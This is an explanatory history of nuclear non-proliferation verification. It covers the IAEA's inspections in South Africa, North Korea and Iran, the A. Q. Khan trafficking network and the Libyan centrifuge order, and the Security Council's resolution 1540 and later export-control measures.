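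Suppose a plant takes in 100 tonnes of natural uranium, which contains about 710 kg of uranium-235. It puts 210 kg into highly enriched uranium and leaves 500 kg in the depleted uranium. If inspectors misjudge the amount of uranium-235 in the depleted uranium by 5%, they will be off by 25 kg, an amount the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb.

The team therefore checked the balance against the plant's daily operations. The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) reports that inspectors obtained accounting and operating records, including electricity use from 1980 onwards. Enrichment uses electricity, so a secret production run should appear in these figures unless someone had altered them too. South Africa had to keep records for only five years, but many went back to the mid-1970s. In the PNNL interviews, one inspector recalls reconstructing 15 years of operations with hand calculators.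 The FBI and agencies in other countries dated samples of the paper and ink and confirmed that the records were authentic.

In September 1992 the team reported that it had found no evidence that the list was incomplete, although the uranium-235 balances at two enrichment plants showed "apparent discrepancies". It went back four times and examined thousands of records. By September 1993 it had reduced the discrepancy at the pilot plant to a level that normal uncertainty could explain. It gave lower priority to the second plant, which South Africa had designed to make only low-enriched uranium.

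### Six bombs and their logbooks

On 24 March 1993, President F. W. de Klerk told parliament that South Africa had built nuclear weapons and dismantled them before joining the NPT. The country had completed six bombs and made the uranium core for a seventh. South Africa had melted down the uranium and included it in its 1991 list without explaining what it had been for. Stumpf argues that the country had no duty to explain, because the NPT applies only from the date a state joins and the IAEA had asked only about existing material and facilities.

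That is a reasonable reading of the treaty, but it lets a state declare all its material and still conceal a former weapons programme. In 1992, acting on information they had received, inspectors visited Vastrap, an air force range in the Kalahari desert. They saw a corrugated metal building that their hosts described as a store and workshop, took samples and found no evidence of a nuclear test. Nobody had tested a bomb there, but South Africa had dug two test shafts in the 1970s. Stumpf says the country built a corrugated iron shed over one of them in 1987, which was probably the building the inspectors saw.

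Demetrius Perricos, who led the team, says that if South Africa had not raised the subject of weapons, the IAEA would have had to, because the country had more highly enriched uranium than its research reactor could account for. He may be right, but the Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* notes that the agency's 1992 report mentioned no sign of a weapons programme.

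De Klerk's disclosure gave inspectors a second set of records to compare with the first. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) explains that inspectors traced the weapons-grade uranium from the Atomic Energy Corporation to the arms manufacturer and back, and concluded that all of it had been returned. South Africa had also kept logbooks for each bomb and for some of the parts. Perricos and a Norwegian colleague who could follow Afrikaans spent about four days in a vault matching the numbers on the parts to the logbooks. In July 1993 inspectors watched workers fill the test shafts with sand and concrete.

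South Africa had finished destroying most of the programme's secret documents the day before de Klerk's speech, and nobody had recorded how much natural and depleted uranium the programme had used. The IAEA could tolerate these gaps in the evidence because South Africa let inspectors go wherever they asked and talk to the people who had run the programme. A document may be missing by accident or because someone is hiding something, and inspectors can often tell which only by checking other documents, visiting sites and talking to people.

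South Africa had good reasons to help with the check, because its government no longer feared a Soviet-backed attack and wanted to end the country's isolation. Even so, Stumpf says, the check took 21 months. He also says the outside pressure was sometimes unnecessary.

### Dating North Korea's plutonium

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985 but had no safeguards agreement in force until April 1992, although the treaty allows only about 18 months to bring one into force. On 4 May 1992 it submitted its first declaration. It said it had separated plutonium only once, in the spring of 1990, when it recovered about 100 grams from a few damaged fuel rods from its small reactor at Yongbyon. That is roughly one-eightieth of what the IAEA considers enough for a bomb.

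North Korea had separated the plutonium in a large, unfinished plant it called the Radiochemical Laboratory. Inspectors wiped the insides of the plant's glove boxes, the sealed cabinets where workers handle freshly purified plutonium. Participants in the PNNL interviews recall that North Korea allowed this voluntarily and did not realise how much analysis of the wipes could reveal.

Reactor plutonium contains some plutonium-241, which decays into another element, americium-241. Reprocessing removes the americium, so the amount that builds up afterwards shows how long ago the separation took place. The half-life of plutonium-241 is 14.3 years, according to the National Isotope Development Center's *Plutonium-241* (2024), so after t years:

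fraction decayed = 1 − 2^(−t ÷ 14.3)

This gives 4.7% after one year, 9.2% after two and 13.5% after three. A laboratory compares the americium with the plutonium-241 that remains. Americium-241 itself decays so slowly that it makes almost no difference over a few years, so:

years since separation ≈ 14.3 × log₂(1 + americium-241 ÷ plutonium-241)

If a sample has 5 atoms of americium for every 100 of plutonium-241, someone separated the plutonium about a year earlier. Ten atoms means about two years, and 16 means about three.

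By North Korea's account, all the plutonium should have been about two years old in mid-1992. But *North Korean Plutonium Production* (Albright, 1994) reports that the IAEA's results pointed to separate operations in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

In *How Old Is It?*, Fitzgerald and Inn used the method to date a 38-year-old reference sample to within two weeks of its documented date. Dust from a glove box is harder to date because workers may not have removed all the americium, or material from different years may have mixed. Leftover americium makes a sample look older than it is, so the calculated age is a maximum (Williams, Gaffney and Kristo, *Radiochronometry Guidance*, 2016).

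North Korea could therefore have argued that the samples dated to 1989 were badly purified plutonium from 1990. Leftover americium could not explain the samples dated to 1991, because it makes plutonium look older. Workers could have reset the date by purifying the old plutonium again, but North Korea had declared only one operation.

Other measurements conflicted with the declaration. If the plutonium and the waste had come from the same fuel rods, the plutonium in both should have had the same mix of isotopes, but it did not. Hans Blix, the IAEA's Director General, compared the plutonium and the waste to two gloves that did not match. North Korea replied that waste from a small experiment in 1975 had mixed with the newer waste. Some American and IAEA officials thought North Korea's explanations might account for a few of the inconsistencies, but not for the glove-box measurements.

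### Grams or kilograms

Inspectors could not work out from the dates how much plutonium North Korea had made, because a gram and a kilogram separated on the same day contain the same proportion of americium.

The IAEA considered two explanations. North Korea might have reprocessed extra fuel from its Soviet-supplied research reactor, which would have yielded at most a few tens of grams of plutonium, or it might have taken much more fuel from the small Yongbyon reactor and separated several kilograms. That reactor had shut down for 70 to 100 days in 1989, long enough to replace many of its fuel rods, but North Korea said nearly all the original fuel was still inside. Albright thought North Korea might have separated 6 to 13 kg, enough for one or perhaps two bombs, but warned that such estimates could be too high because no analyst wanted to be caught underestimating.

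Inspectors could have narrowed the range by measuring the reprocessing waste. They could also have tested fuel rods from chosen positions in the reactor to see whether the rods had been there since it started in 1986. Kang later proposed sampling the reactor's graphite, in which trace impurities change as the reactor makes plutonium. The samples could show how much plutonium the reactor had made in total, without operating records, but not how much of it North Korea had separated. All of these methods required North Korea's permission.

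### The building that lost a storey

American satellite photographs suggested where the missing waste might be. Early pictures of a site near the research reactor showed a pattern of round and square holes typical of Soviet-designed waste stores, and similar to one at a site in Iraq. In later pictures, earth and landscaping covered the holes. Near the Radiochemical Laboratory, someone had piled earth around the lower floor of a two-storey building, so that it appeared to have only one. Trenches suggested that pipes connected the building to the laboratory.

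Inspectors visited this second building in September 1992. Albright (2000), in *Presentations by David Albright*, says their hosts first took them to a coal plant and let them see the right building three days later, without their equipment. They saw a single-storey building under military control, with no sign of a basement. Albright's two accounts differ on whether the inspectors had American information about the building before the visit.

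North Korea refused another visit. It said that both sites were military and that the IAEA was using information from a hostile state. The IAEA replied that a military site was not exempt if the agency had reason to think it mattered to safeguards, and that its own samples had first raised the doubts.

On 9 February 1993 Blix requested a special inspection of both sites. His staff showed the Board of Governors the satellite pictures, and on 25 February the Board called access "essential and urgent". The Board had reaffirmed the right to special inspections a year earlier and was now backing its use.

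North Korea again refused, citing a joint American and South Korean military exercise, and on 12 March it gave notice that it would leave the NPT. The *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) records that on 1 April, seven weeks after Blix's request, the Board found North Korea in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council.

The IAEA had done much better than in Iraq, where it missed a secret programme during almost two decades of inspections. In North Korea it noticed the first inconsistencies about two months after inspections began. The Security Council's members, above all the United States and China, would decide what happened next.

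### A bargain over future plutonium

In May 1993 the Council, with China abstaining, asked North Korea to reconsider its withdrawal and admit the inspectors, but imposed no penalty. In June, after talks with the United States, North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect, but still would not allow the special inspection.

In May 1994 North Korea began removing the fuel from the small reactor. The IAEA wanted to select a few hundred of the roughly 8,000 rods and record their positions, because this was its best chance to learn whether the fuel was the reactor's original load. North Korea refused. It worked around the clock with a new unloading machine and by late May had removed nearly half the fuel. On 2 June the IAEA said it could no longer select the rods it needed.

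The United States then sought sanctions in the Security Council, but China and Japan opposed them. The Board of Governors, acting on its own, suspended technical aid worth about $250,000 a year. North Korea responded by leaving the IAEA, but it still had to accept inspections under the NPT.

Former President Jimmy Carter feared that sanctions could lead to war and went to Pyongyang to meet North Korea's leader, Kim Il Sung. North Korea agreed to a freeze, and in October 1994 the country signed the Agreed Framework with the United States. North Korea would stop operating its reactor and reprocessing plant and would not separate plutonium from the unloaded fuel. In return it would receive two light-water reactors, which are less suited to making weapons material, and 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year. IAEA inspectors would monitor the freeze.

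North Korea did not have to resolve the questions about its past plutonium until much of the work on the new reactors was complete, just before their key nuclear parts arrived. Negotiators expected construction to reach that point in about five years. By 2000 construction was so far behind schedule that Jon Wolfsthal, who had worked on the unloaded fuel for the US Department of Energy, thought the parts might not be needed until 2007.

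It was a defensible choice. Albright estimated that the unloaded fuel contained 25 kg of plutonium, give or take 8 kg, which was more than North Korea could already have separated. Two larger reactors under construction could have increased its capacity to produce plutonium more than tenfold. The agreement kept all of this out of use for eight years. But it put off the special inspection that the Board had called urgent, and the IAEA never carried it out.

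### Withdrawal, a test and sanctions

The Agreed Framework collapsed after American officials accused North Korea in October 2002 of secretly working on uranium enrichment, with technology from A. Q. Khan. The United States and its partners stopped the oil shipments. North Korea then expelled the inspectors, who left on 31 December, according to the Nautilus Institute's *Getting Back to Go* (2003). On 10 January 2003 it announced that it would leave the NPT the next day, saying it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993.

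The Board reported North Korea to the Security Council again in February 2003. China opposed pressure through the Council, which took no action. Six governments began talks instead, and the Congressional Research Service's *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons* (2010) describes a 2005 statement in which the six agreed on verifiable denuclearisation. North Korea still tested a nuclear device on 9 October 2006, with a yield of less than a kiloton.

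Five days later the Council unanimously passed resolution 1718, its first to impose sanctions over North Korea's nuclear programme. It restricted trade in heavy weapons, nuclear and missile technology, and luxury goods. According to *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program*, it also demanded that North Korea stop nuclear and missile tests, return to the NPT and end its weapons programmes. The resolution came more than 13 years after the Board's first report. The explosion persuaded China to support sanctions, which evidence from samples and satellites had failed to do.

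In June 2008, during further talks, North Korea reportedly declared 37 kg of plutonium. The talks stalled that December, largely because North Korea would not promise in writing to let inspectors take samples, the technique that had revealed problems with its first declaration. It expelled the inspectors again in April 2009.

As of 2026, North Korea has nuclear weapons and no IAEA inspectors. It had tested six devices by September 2017, and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated in 2025 that it had about 50 warheads. The major powers no longer agree even on enforcing the sanctions against it. In March 2024 Russia vetoed renewing the UN expert panel that monitored those sanctions.

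### Why special inspections are rare

A special inspection can work well when the state wants it. In 1992 Romania's new government asked for one after finding that the communist regime had secretly separated about 100 milligrams of plutonium in 1985. The IAEA confirmed the finding, and its Board reported it to the Security Council for information only. Nobody had reason to seek a penalty, because the amount was tiny and the new government was revealing what its predecessor had done.

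A special inspection is much riskier for the IAEA when the state does not consent. Perricos recalls that staff had avoided special inspections because asking for one implied suspicion. Van Moyland observed that, after North Korea, governments might also take a request as a signal to the Security Council. The agency would then need enough evidence to name a site, a majority on the Board and some prospect that the Council would respond to a refusal. If the Council did nothing, other states would learn that they could refuse too.

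Inspectors have therefore preferred voluntary visits and, in states that have accepted the Additional Protocol, the more routine access it allows. Stumpf also thought openness worked better than special inspections, which he said easily became confrontational. But South Africa had already decided to give up its bombs, and a state still hiding a programme has little reason to be open.

### Leaving the treaty

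North Korea also showed that a state caught breaking the NPT's rules could leave the treaty. Leaving normally ends comprehensive safeguards too, because the safeguards agreement lasts only as long as the state belongs to the treaty. A State Department analyst had warned of this loophole before governments signed the NPT.

From 2004, several Western governments proposed making it harder to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Members would hold an emergency meeting when a state gave notice of withdrawal, and the state would remain responsible for earlier violations. It would also have to return nuclear equipment it had imported as a member, or keep it under inspection.

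Iran, Egypt and other non-aligned states objected that Article X gives every member a sovereign right to leave. Some also saw the proposals as a new burden on states without nuclear weapons while the nuclear-weapon states were slow to disarm. NPT conferences work by consensus, so a few objections were enough to block an agreement. Amending the treaty would be harder, because an amendment needs the approval of a majority of members, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every member then on the IAEA's Board. The 2010 review conference recorded the different views without adopting new rules. Members have not agreed whether North Korea's withdrawal was valid, and the chairs of their meetings have avoided the question by keeping the country's nameplate out of sight.

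The Security Council went a little further in 2009 with resolution 1887, in which it promised to address any notice of withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty without delay and encouraged exporters to reserve the right to take back what they had sold. That right could matter if Iran carries out its threats to leave the treaty, since Russia built Iran's power reactor at Bushehr. It would have made little difference in North Korea, which had built the reactor and reprocessing plant at Yongbyon itself.

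## The Khan network 2003-04: rules reach private traffickers

A. Q. Khan, the metallurgist behind Pakistan's centrifuge programme, supplied the enrichment technology that American officials accused North Korea of hiding in 2002. He also sold to Iran and Libya. He worked through private businessmen and small firms. The rules that governments had agreed since 1968 barely applied to them, because those rules were promises between governments.

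### How a buyer became a seller

While working for Urenco's Dutch contractor, Khan learned how centrifuges worked and, more importantly, which companies sold the parts, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2005). He used those contacts to equip Pakistan's own enrichment plant. By the mid-1980s he had a government laboratory, a working design and suppliers who knew what a centrifuge plant needed, and the same people could equip a plant for another customer.

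Much of the public information about these suppliers comes from B. S. A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai who met Khan while selling air conditioning to his laboratory. The Royal Malaysia Police's *Press Release by Inspector General of Police* (2004) summarises what Tahir told investigators, though he had an obvious reason to play down his own role. He described a group with no fixed hierarchy, including Swiss, German, British and Turkish middlemen, some of whom had known Khan since his years in the Netherlands. Some manufacturers guessed what the parts were for, but others did not, because similar parts are used in oil drilling and water treatment equipment.

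### An order for 10,000 centrifuges

Libya became a good customer of Khan's only after many years. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008) says Khan offered it centrifuge technology in January 1984, but a senior Libyan official turned him down because the country lacked skilled people. A second deal, in 1991, brought drawings and some components, which the Libyans thought were poor value. After the UN imposed an embargo on Libya in 1992, much of the equipment Libya had ordered stayed in storage in Dubai.

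Libya got back in touch in 1995. Two years later it received 20 assembled centrifuges of an older type and parts for 200 more. In September 2000 it received two of a more advanced model and ordered 5,000, later raising the order to 10,000. A machine of this type does roughly 5 units of enrichment work a year, and making 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium takes about 5,000 units, so the plant could in principle have produced:

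10,000 × 5 ÷ 5,000 = 10 bombs' worth of uranium a year

RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux* estimates that the order required about a million parts. Dawn's *Khan network supplied N-parts made in Europe, Southeast Asia* reports that the network chose a workshop for each component according to the materials and machines it needed. Fourteen types of aluminium part went to SCOPE, an engineering company near Kuala Lumpur with about 30 permanent staff. Tahir told the company that the parts were for the oil and gas industry.

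In April 2002 Tahir placed a Swiss engineer, Urs Tinner, in the factory as a consultant. Tinner's father and brother helped obtain the machine tools, most of them from Britain and France. SCOPE bought 300 tonnes of aluminium from the Singapore subsidiary of a German company. The suppliers' 1992 dual-use list covers only aluminium alloys strong enough for a centrifuge's spinning rotor, so it did not cover the weaker grades SCOPE was buying for the stationary parts. Urs Tinner took back each drawing when the part was finished. He said he was protecting trade secrets, and the staff believed him.

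Between December 2002 and August 2003, SCOPE sent four consignments to a trading company in Dubai under a contract worth about 13 million ringgit ($3.4 million). Other suppliers were working on the rest of the plant, including Turkish businessmen who provided power supplies and castings. A British middleman helped plan a workshop in Libya, equipped with machines from Spain and Italy, to make the parts that nobody abroad would supply. The rotor is the hardest part of a centrifuge to make, and the IAEA found that no rotors for the advanced centrifuges ever arrived.

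### The BBC China

American intelligence had penetrated the SCOPE factory and followed the fourth consignment by satellite, according to a press account reposted in OODA Loop's *A Tale of Nuclear Proliferation*. In Dubai the containers were relabelled "used machinery" and loaded onto the BBC China, a German-owned ship bound for Libya. The ship's owner agreed to divert it to Taranto in southern Italy, where officials removed five containers on 4 October 2003.

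The wooden boxes inside had SCOPE's logo on them and held 2,208 casings, 2,208 molecular pumps, 10,549 positioners and six other kinds of part. If each centrifuge needs one casing, this was enough for about a fifth of Libya's order. Tahir said that a Turkish supplier's castings on the same ship went on to Libya, and that he sent a batch of power supplies through Dubai two weeks later without trouble. The Royal Malaysia Police found this suspicious. A simpler explanation is that Western intelligence knew about some of the suppliers but not others.

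On 19 December Libya announced that it was giving up its nuclear weapons programme. The Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network* says the seizure spurred Muammar Gaddafi to do so, but it was probably only one reason. Libya had opened secret talks with Britain and the United States in March 2003 and wanted an end to American sanctions. The seizure made it much harder for Libya to keep the centrifuges out of those talks.

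IAEA inspectors had not found Libya's programme. The country had been under comprehensive safeguards since 1980, and for two decades it imported uranium and centrifuge equipment without reporting them. It had no Additional Protocol, but even with one, inspectors would probably have needed a tip, as they had at Tarmiya in Iraq.

### How much is certain

The IAEA calls a statement by Libya "consistent" if the evidence supports it, and "not inconsistent" if there is too little evidence to confirm it but nothing credible against it. It rates Libya's account of the order for 10,000 machines "consistent", because the equipment, environmental samples, shipping papers and interviews all supported it. It rates the account of Khan's early dealings with Libya "not inconsistent". Libya left those contacts out of its first account and described them only after members of the network had talked to the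 agency.

The network also delivered about 2 tonnes of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges spin. Tahir said Khan had told him of a shipment by air from Pakistan. The IAEA established the route but could not confirm where the uranium came from. Two tonnes of the gas made from natural uranium would contain less than 10 kg of uranium-235, well short of the amount needed for a bomb, and Libya could not make more of the gas.

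In late 2001 or early 2002 Libya also received papers on how to design and build a nuclear weapon. The IAEA found no sign that anyone there had worked from them. It was more worried about what members of the network still had. This included electronic weapons information, some of it more up to date than a related document found in Iran. Inspectors can count and seal centrifuges, but they cannot know how many copies of a computer file exist.

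Khan's sale to Iran is well established, but some of the details are not. Iranian scientists told the IAEA that they had seen and received some of the equipment Libya had left in Dubai. Tahir said he had shipped two containers of used centrifuges from Dubai to Iran in 1994 or 1995, and that an Iranian had paid about $3 million in cash. He is the only source for the detail that the cash was carried in two briefcases.

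The evidence is weakest for North Korea. The broadcaster RFE/RL reported in 2004 that Pakistan had admitted Khan was involved in selling nuclear parts to North Korea, and President Pervez Musharraf later wrote that Khan had transferred nearly two dozen centrifuges. No inspector has been able to check these accounts. North Korea showed visiting American scientists an enrichment plant in 2010, so it had mastered the technology by then, but it is unclear how much Khan contributed.

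### What the law did not reach

Malaysia had no law controlling the parts SCOPE made. Its nuclear licensing board looked at photographs of the seized cargo and said the parts could belong to many industrial or household devices. The police were defending a Malaysian company when they reported this, but their point about the law seems sound. They also noted that most of the middlemen came from European countries that did have export controls.

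The network also operated in countries that had export laws. The IAEA listed 13 countries where entities had made or shipped equipment for Libya, and eight of them belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Export laws generally apply to goods that leave a country's territory, so a Swiss engineer who arranged for a Malaysian factory to make parts for a buyer in Dubai was exporting nothing from Switzerland. The goods were only passing through Dubai, and few governments checked goods in transit.

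### A law for every state

On 28 April 2004 the UN Security Council unanimously adopted *Resolution 1540 (2004)*, which covers nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and missiles and other means of delivering them. It forbids states to support any "non-State actor" that seeks such weapons. It also requires every state to pass and enforce laws that stop individuals and companies from making, acquiring or trading in them, or from financing or assisting anyone who does.

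A further paragraph requires states to account for and guard sensitive materials and equipment, police their borders and license exports. The controls must also cover brokers, goods in transit, and the financing and transport of a sale, all of which the Libyan order had involved. But the resolution only "calls upon" states to draw up lists of controlled items when necessary, so a state can have an export law that doesn't say clearly which items it covers.

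The resolution defines a non-State actor as a person or entity "not acting under the lawful authority of any State". Khan ran a government laboratory, and some of the goods left Pakistan by air, but he still met this definition if he sold the technology without permission, as Pakistan said he did.

The Council did not need a treaty because UN members have agreed, in Article 25 of the UN Charter, to carry out its decisions. It acted under Chapter VII of the Charter, which covers threats to international peace. It had normally used those powers to deal with a particular country or conflict. The main precedent for a general law was resolution 1373, which obliged all states to make financing terrorism a crime. The Council passed that resolution 17 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

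### The objections to the Council as lawmaker

Many governments were uneasy about this, including some that agreed with the aim. The United Nations' *Speakers in Security Council Debate on Weapons of Mass Destruction Express Doubts* (2004) summarises a debate held six days before the vote. India objected that the Council was taking on new powers to legislate and upsetting its balance with the General Assembly, where every member has a vote. South Africa said that making each state change its laws in this way would be "unjust and unsustainable", and complained that the draft ignored the spread of weapons to states and barely mentioned disarmament.

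Brazil and Algeria thought Article 25 was sufficient without Chapter VII, which some governments feared could be used to justify force. Pakistan doubted that the Council had the right to prescribe laws, and its ambassador argued that a body where five nuclear-armed states hold vetoes was the wrong one to oversee non-proliferation. Pakistan had just admitted that its citizens ran the network, which weakened its claim that existing treaties could deal with most of the threat.

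Britain replied that only the Council could act quickly enough, and that nobody knew how long a treaty would take or whether states would agree on one. France stressed that each state would choose its own penalties. The sponsors revised the draft three times. They added a reference to disarmament and, at China's request, removed a reference to interdiction (stopping suspicious shipments). Pakistan then voted in favour but repeated that the Council "cannot legislate for the world" (Pakistan Mission to the UN's *Security Council Resolution on Non-Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction*).

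The critics had a reasonable point about legitimacy, but a treaty was not a very promising alternative, because it would have bound only the states that joined, and states can be slow to join, as they were with the Additional Protocol. Resolution 1540 bound all states at once, including those outside the NPT.

### Two decades of filling in the forms

Passing national laws took much longer. APLN's *Security Council Resolution 1540 (2004)* notes that the resolution set no deadline for them. States only had to submit a first report within six months. Pakistan passed an export control law in September 2004, the United Arab Emirates in 2007 and Malaysia in 2010. By early 2026, six of the eleven members of ASEAN, the Southeast Asian regional association, had such laws, according to UNODA's *1540er Issue #4* (2026), a newsletter from the UN's disarmament office.

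By March 2026, 185 states had sent a first report to the committee that oversees the resolution. The committee's 2022 review put implementation at 56 per cent worldwide, an increase of about 6 per cent since 2016. Stimson Center's *UNSCR 1540 at 20 Years* explains that this figure is the share of boxes filled in on a standard form for each country. A law that nobody enforces therefore counts as much as one that customs officers apply every day. The 1540 Committee's *1540 Matrices* says that the forms are not a tool for measuring compliance.

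The committee's mandate runs until November 2032, and its next review is due by December 2027. It began 2026 without a chair. Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2026) adds that in March only six of the committee's nine expert posts were filled, and that Russia wanted the committee to direct the experts strictly while the United States wanted to give them more freedom.

The committee had no chair mainly because Council members could not agree on who would lead any of their committees, not because of the resolution. By August the main dispute was over the Iran sanctions committee. On 19 August the elected members protested that the deadlock had lasted eight months, according to *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock* (Massoud, 2026). Routine work on the resolution continued, and Britain submitted its committee's annual programme in place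 of a chair.

### Stopping ships and watching unlisted goods

The United States had already started a separate effort to stop shipments in transit. In December 2002 Spanish marines boarded the So San, a ship carrying North Korean Scud missiles to Yemen, but the United States let it continue because it had no legal ground to seize the cargo. On 31 May 2003 President George W. Bush announced the Proliferation Security Initiative, whose members promise to search suspicious ships and aircraft under their existing legal powers and to share intelligence about them.

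More than 100 states have endorsed the initiative, but China has not joined. It has no treaty or secretariat, and it creates no new right to board a ship on the high seas, where a search normally needs the consent of the country where the ship is registered. The United States therefore signed agreements with Liberia, Panama and other countries with large shipping registers to get that consent quickly. American officials have cited the BBC China as an early success. Some of that credit is doubtful, since the investigation was much older than the initiative and governments could have asked a German shipowner for help without it.

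In May 2004, members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed to require a licence even for unlisted items if the exporter knew, or its government had told it, that they might be for a nuclear weapon. This "catch-all" rule can cover goods such as SCOPE's aluminium. But it depends on someone knowing what the goods are for, and it would not have bound Singapore or Malaysia, which were not members.

Bush had also proposed in February 2004 that members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group refuse to sell enrichment and reprocessing technology to any state that did not already have a full-scale working plant. Other members disliked permanently dividing states into those that could buy the technology and those that could not. In 2011 the group settled for a list of conditions, including that the buyer belong to the NPT and comply with its safeguards agreement. These conditions went further than the "restraint"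 of the 1970s, but they would have done little to stop Khan, who sold such technology without asking any supplier government.

### Terrorism or Khan?

The public exposure of the Khan network cannot have started either resolution 1540 or the Proliferation Security Initiative. The resolution came less than seven months after the seizure at Taranto, but Bush had asked the Council for such a resolution on 23 September 2003, eleven days before the seizure, and the Initiative is older still. American officials already knew a good deal about the network by then, so it may have influenced them.

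The attacks of September 2001 probably mattered more than Khan's network to the decision to legislate. They had led to resolution 1373, which set the precedent, and American and British speakers in the April debate talked mainly about al-Qaeda. Khan's known customers were governments, and a resolution written only with him in mind would surely have included more about state buyers.

The effect of Khan's exposure is easier to see in the text's details and timing. France and Russia both mentioned trafficking or black markets in the debate, and the clauses on brokers and trans-shipment closely match the Dubai trade. The exposure also made it harder for Pakistan, then a member of the Council, to block the text.

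### Few convictions

Khan confessed on Pakistani television on 4 February 2004, and Musharraf pardoned him the next day. Khan spent about five years under house arrest, and Pakistan never let foreign investigators question him. Malaysia held Tahir without trial from 2004 to 2008 and then released him.

Courts in three countries convicted at least six people over the Libyan order. In South Africa, police raided a business on 1 September 2004 and found designs from Khan's laboratory and a videotape of its inner workings. Two engineers there, Gerhard Wisser and Daniel Geiges, later received suspended sentences. A German court sentenced Gotthard Lerch to five and a half years in 2008. A Swiss court convicted Urs Tinner, his brother and his father in 2012, but none of them returned to prison, because they had already spent enough time in custody or received a suspended sentence. By then the Swiss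 government had destroyed many of the case files, saying it wanted to keep the weapon designs in them from spreading.

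## Iran 2002-2026: stricter inspection, then its breakdown

In August 2002 an exiled Iranian opposition group announced that Iran was secretly building nuclear plants at Natanz and Arak. When Mohamed ElBaradei, then the IAEA's Director General, visited the enrichment site at Natanz in February 2003, he saw a nearly finished pilot plant beside underground halls with room for about 50,000 centrifuges. Iran had bought the centrifuge technology from the Khan network. The country had belonged to the NPT since 1970, and its safeguards agreement had covered all its nuclear material since 1974.

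### What Iran had failed to report

Building Natanz in secret was probably legal, because Iran still followed the old timetable. Under that timetable, a state normally described a new plant 180 days before nuclear material arrived, and none had yet arrived at Natanz.

Iran's breaches involved small amounts of material. In 1991 it imported about 1.8 tonnes of natural uranium from China without telling the IAEA. It used some of this to test centrifuges at a workshop in Tehran, and it also secretly separated a little plutonium. New Paradigms Forum's *Iran, Nonproliferation, and the IAEA*, a legal history of the case, adds that Iran gave inspectors misleading information. According to NTI's *Iran and the IAEA*, ElBaradei told the Board of Governors in November 2003 that Iran had made "a deliberate counter effort, that spanned many years" to hide what it should have declared.

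Inspectors also found particles of highly enriched uranium on Iranian equipment. Iran said the particles had arrived on second-hand centrifuge parts. The IAEA compared the particles with samples from Pakistan and in 2005 largely accepted Iran's explanation.

The Board avoided the word "non-compliance" in 2003 because using it would have required a report to the Security Council. Britain, France and Germany negotiated with Iran instead. Iran agreed to suspend enrichment, signed the Additional Protocol that December and applied it voluntarily while its parliament considered it. The Arms Control Association's *Iran Slapped for Clandestine Nuclear Activities* reports that the Board asked Iran to act "as if the Protocol were in force". It also describes a CIA warning that Iran might enrich uranium secretly even under the stricter inspections.

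### When a new plant has to be declared

In February 2003 Iran also accepted modified Code 3.1, the rule written after Iraq that requires a state to report a new plant as soon as it decides to build one. The Carnegie Endowment (2009) notes that Iran did this through the usual exchange of letters. In March 2007, days after the Security Council tightened sanctions, Iran wrote that it was going back to the 180-day rule.

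Iran argued that its parliament had never ratified the change. The IAEA's legal adviser (2009) replied that neither side could amend or suspend the arrangement without the other's agreement. Persbo (2010), a verification specialist, thought it debatable whether Iran had broken its commitment.

The dispute mattered because Iran was building another enrichment plant, under a mountain at Fordow, near Qom. Iran told the IAEA about it in September 2009, a few days before the American, British and French leaders revealed it. Because no uranium had arrived, Iran had met the old rule's deadline, but it had missed the new rule's by years. Iran said it had decided to build the plant in 2007, after dropping the new rule, but satellite pictures showed earlier construction at the site. Inspectors first entered the plant on 26 October 2009 (IAEA, 2009).

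Fordow had room for about 3,000 centrifuges. Iran's basic centrifuge, the IR-1, does about 0.9 units of enrichment work a year, so the plant could do about 2,700. Fueling a large power reactor takes roughly 100,000 units a year, while making a bomb takes about 5,000 starting from natural uranium and far fewer starting from reactor-grade uranium. Western governments concluded that Fordow made little sense as a fuel plant.

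### Referral and sanctions

The IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005, after Iran had restarted part of its fuel work. In February 2006, twenty-seven Board members, including Russia and China, voted to report Iran to the Security Council. Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol the same month. In a later report reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2016), the IAEA could still account for Iran's declared material but wrote that its own knowledge of the current programme was "diminishing".

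The UN Security Council adopted six resolutions on Iran between 2006 and 2010 (Congressional Research Service, 2012). It ordered Iran to stop enriching uranium. When Iran refused, the Council banned trade in nuclear and missile technology, froze assets and restricted arms sales. From 2012, American and European sanctions on oil and banking did more economic damage than the Council's measures.

None of this stopped the programme. Iran had a few hundred centrifuges in 2006 and about 19,000 by 2013, roughly half of them running. But by then Iran wanted the sanctions lifted and the other governments wanted fewer centrifuges, so the two sides had something to bargain over.

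### The 2015 agreement

On 14 July 2015 Iran agreed to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action with the five permanent members of the Security Council, Germany and the European Union. It accepted limits and inspections in return for relief from sanctions.

For ten years, Iran was allowed to enrich uranium with no more than 5,060 centrifuges, all of them IR-1s at Natanz. For 15 years, it was not allowed to enrich uranium above 3.67%, enrich any at Fordow, or keep more than 300 kg of low-enriched uranium hexafluoride gas. It shipped about 11 tonnes of enriched material to Russia to get below that limit. It also filled the core of its unfinished reactor at Arak with concrete, because the original design was well suited to making plutonium.

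Inspectors at Natanz could count the centrifuges there but could not have seen Iran install others at a secret site. The agreement therefore let the IAEA monitor the workshops that made centrifuge rotors and bellows, the flexible joints in the rotor, for 20 years. It also let the agency track uranium from the mines and mills for 25 years. To run a secret plant, Iran would have needed hidden supplies of both centrifuges and uranium. Iran also agreed to apply the Additional Protocol again and, as South Asian Voices' *Iran's Tryst with the Modified Code 3.1* notes, the newer rule on declaring plants.

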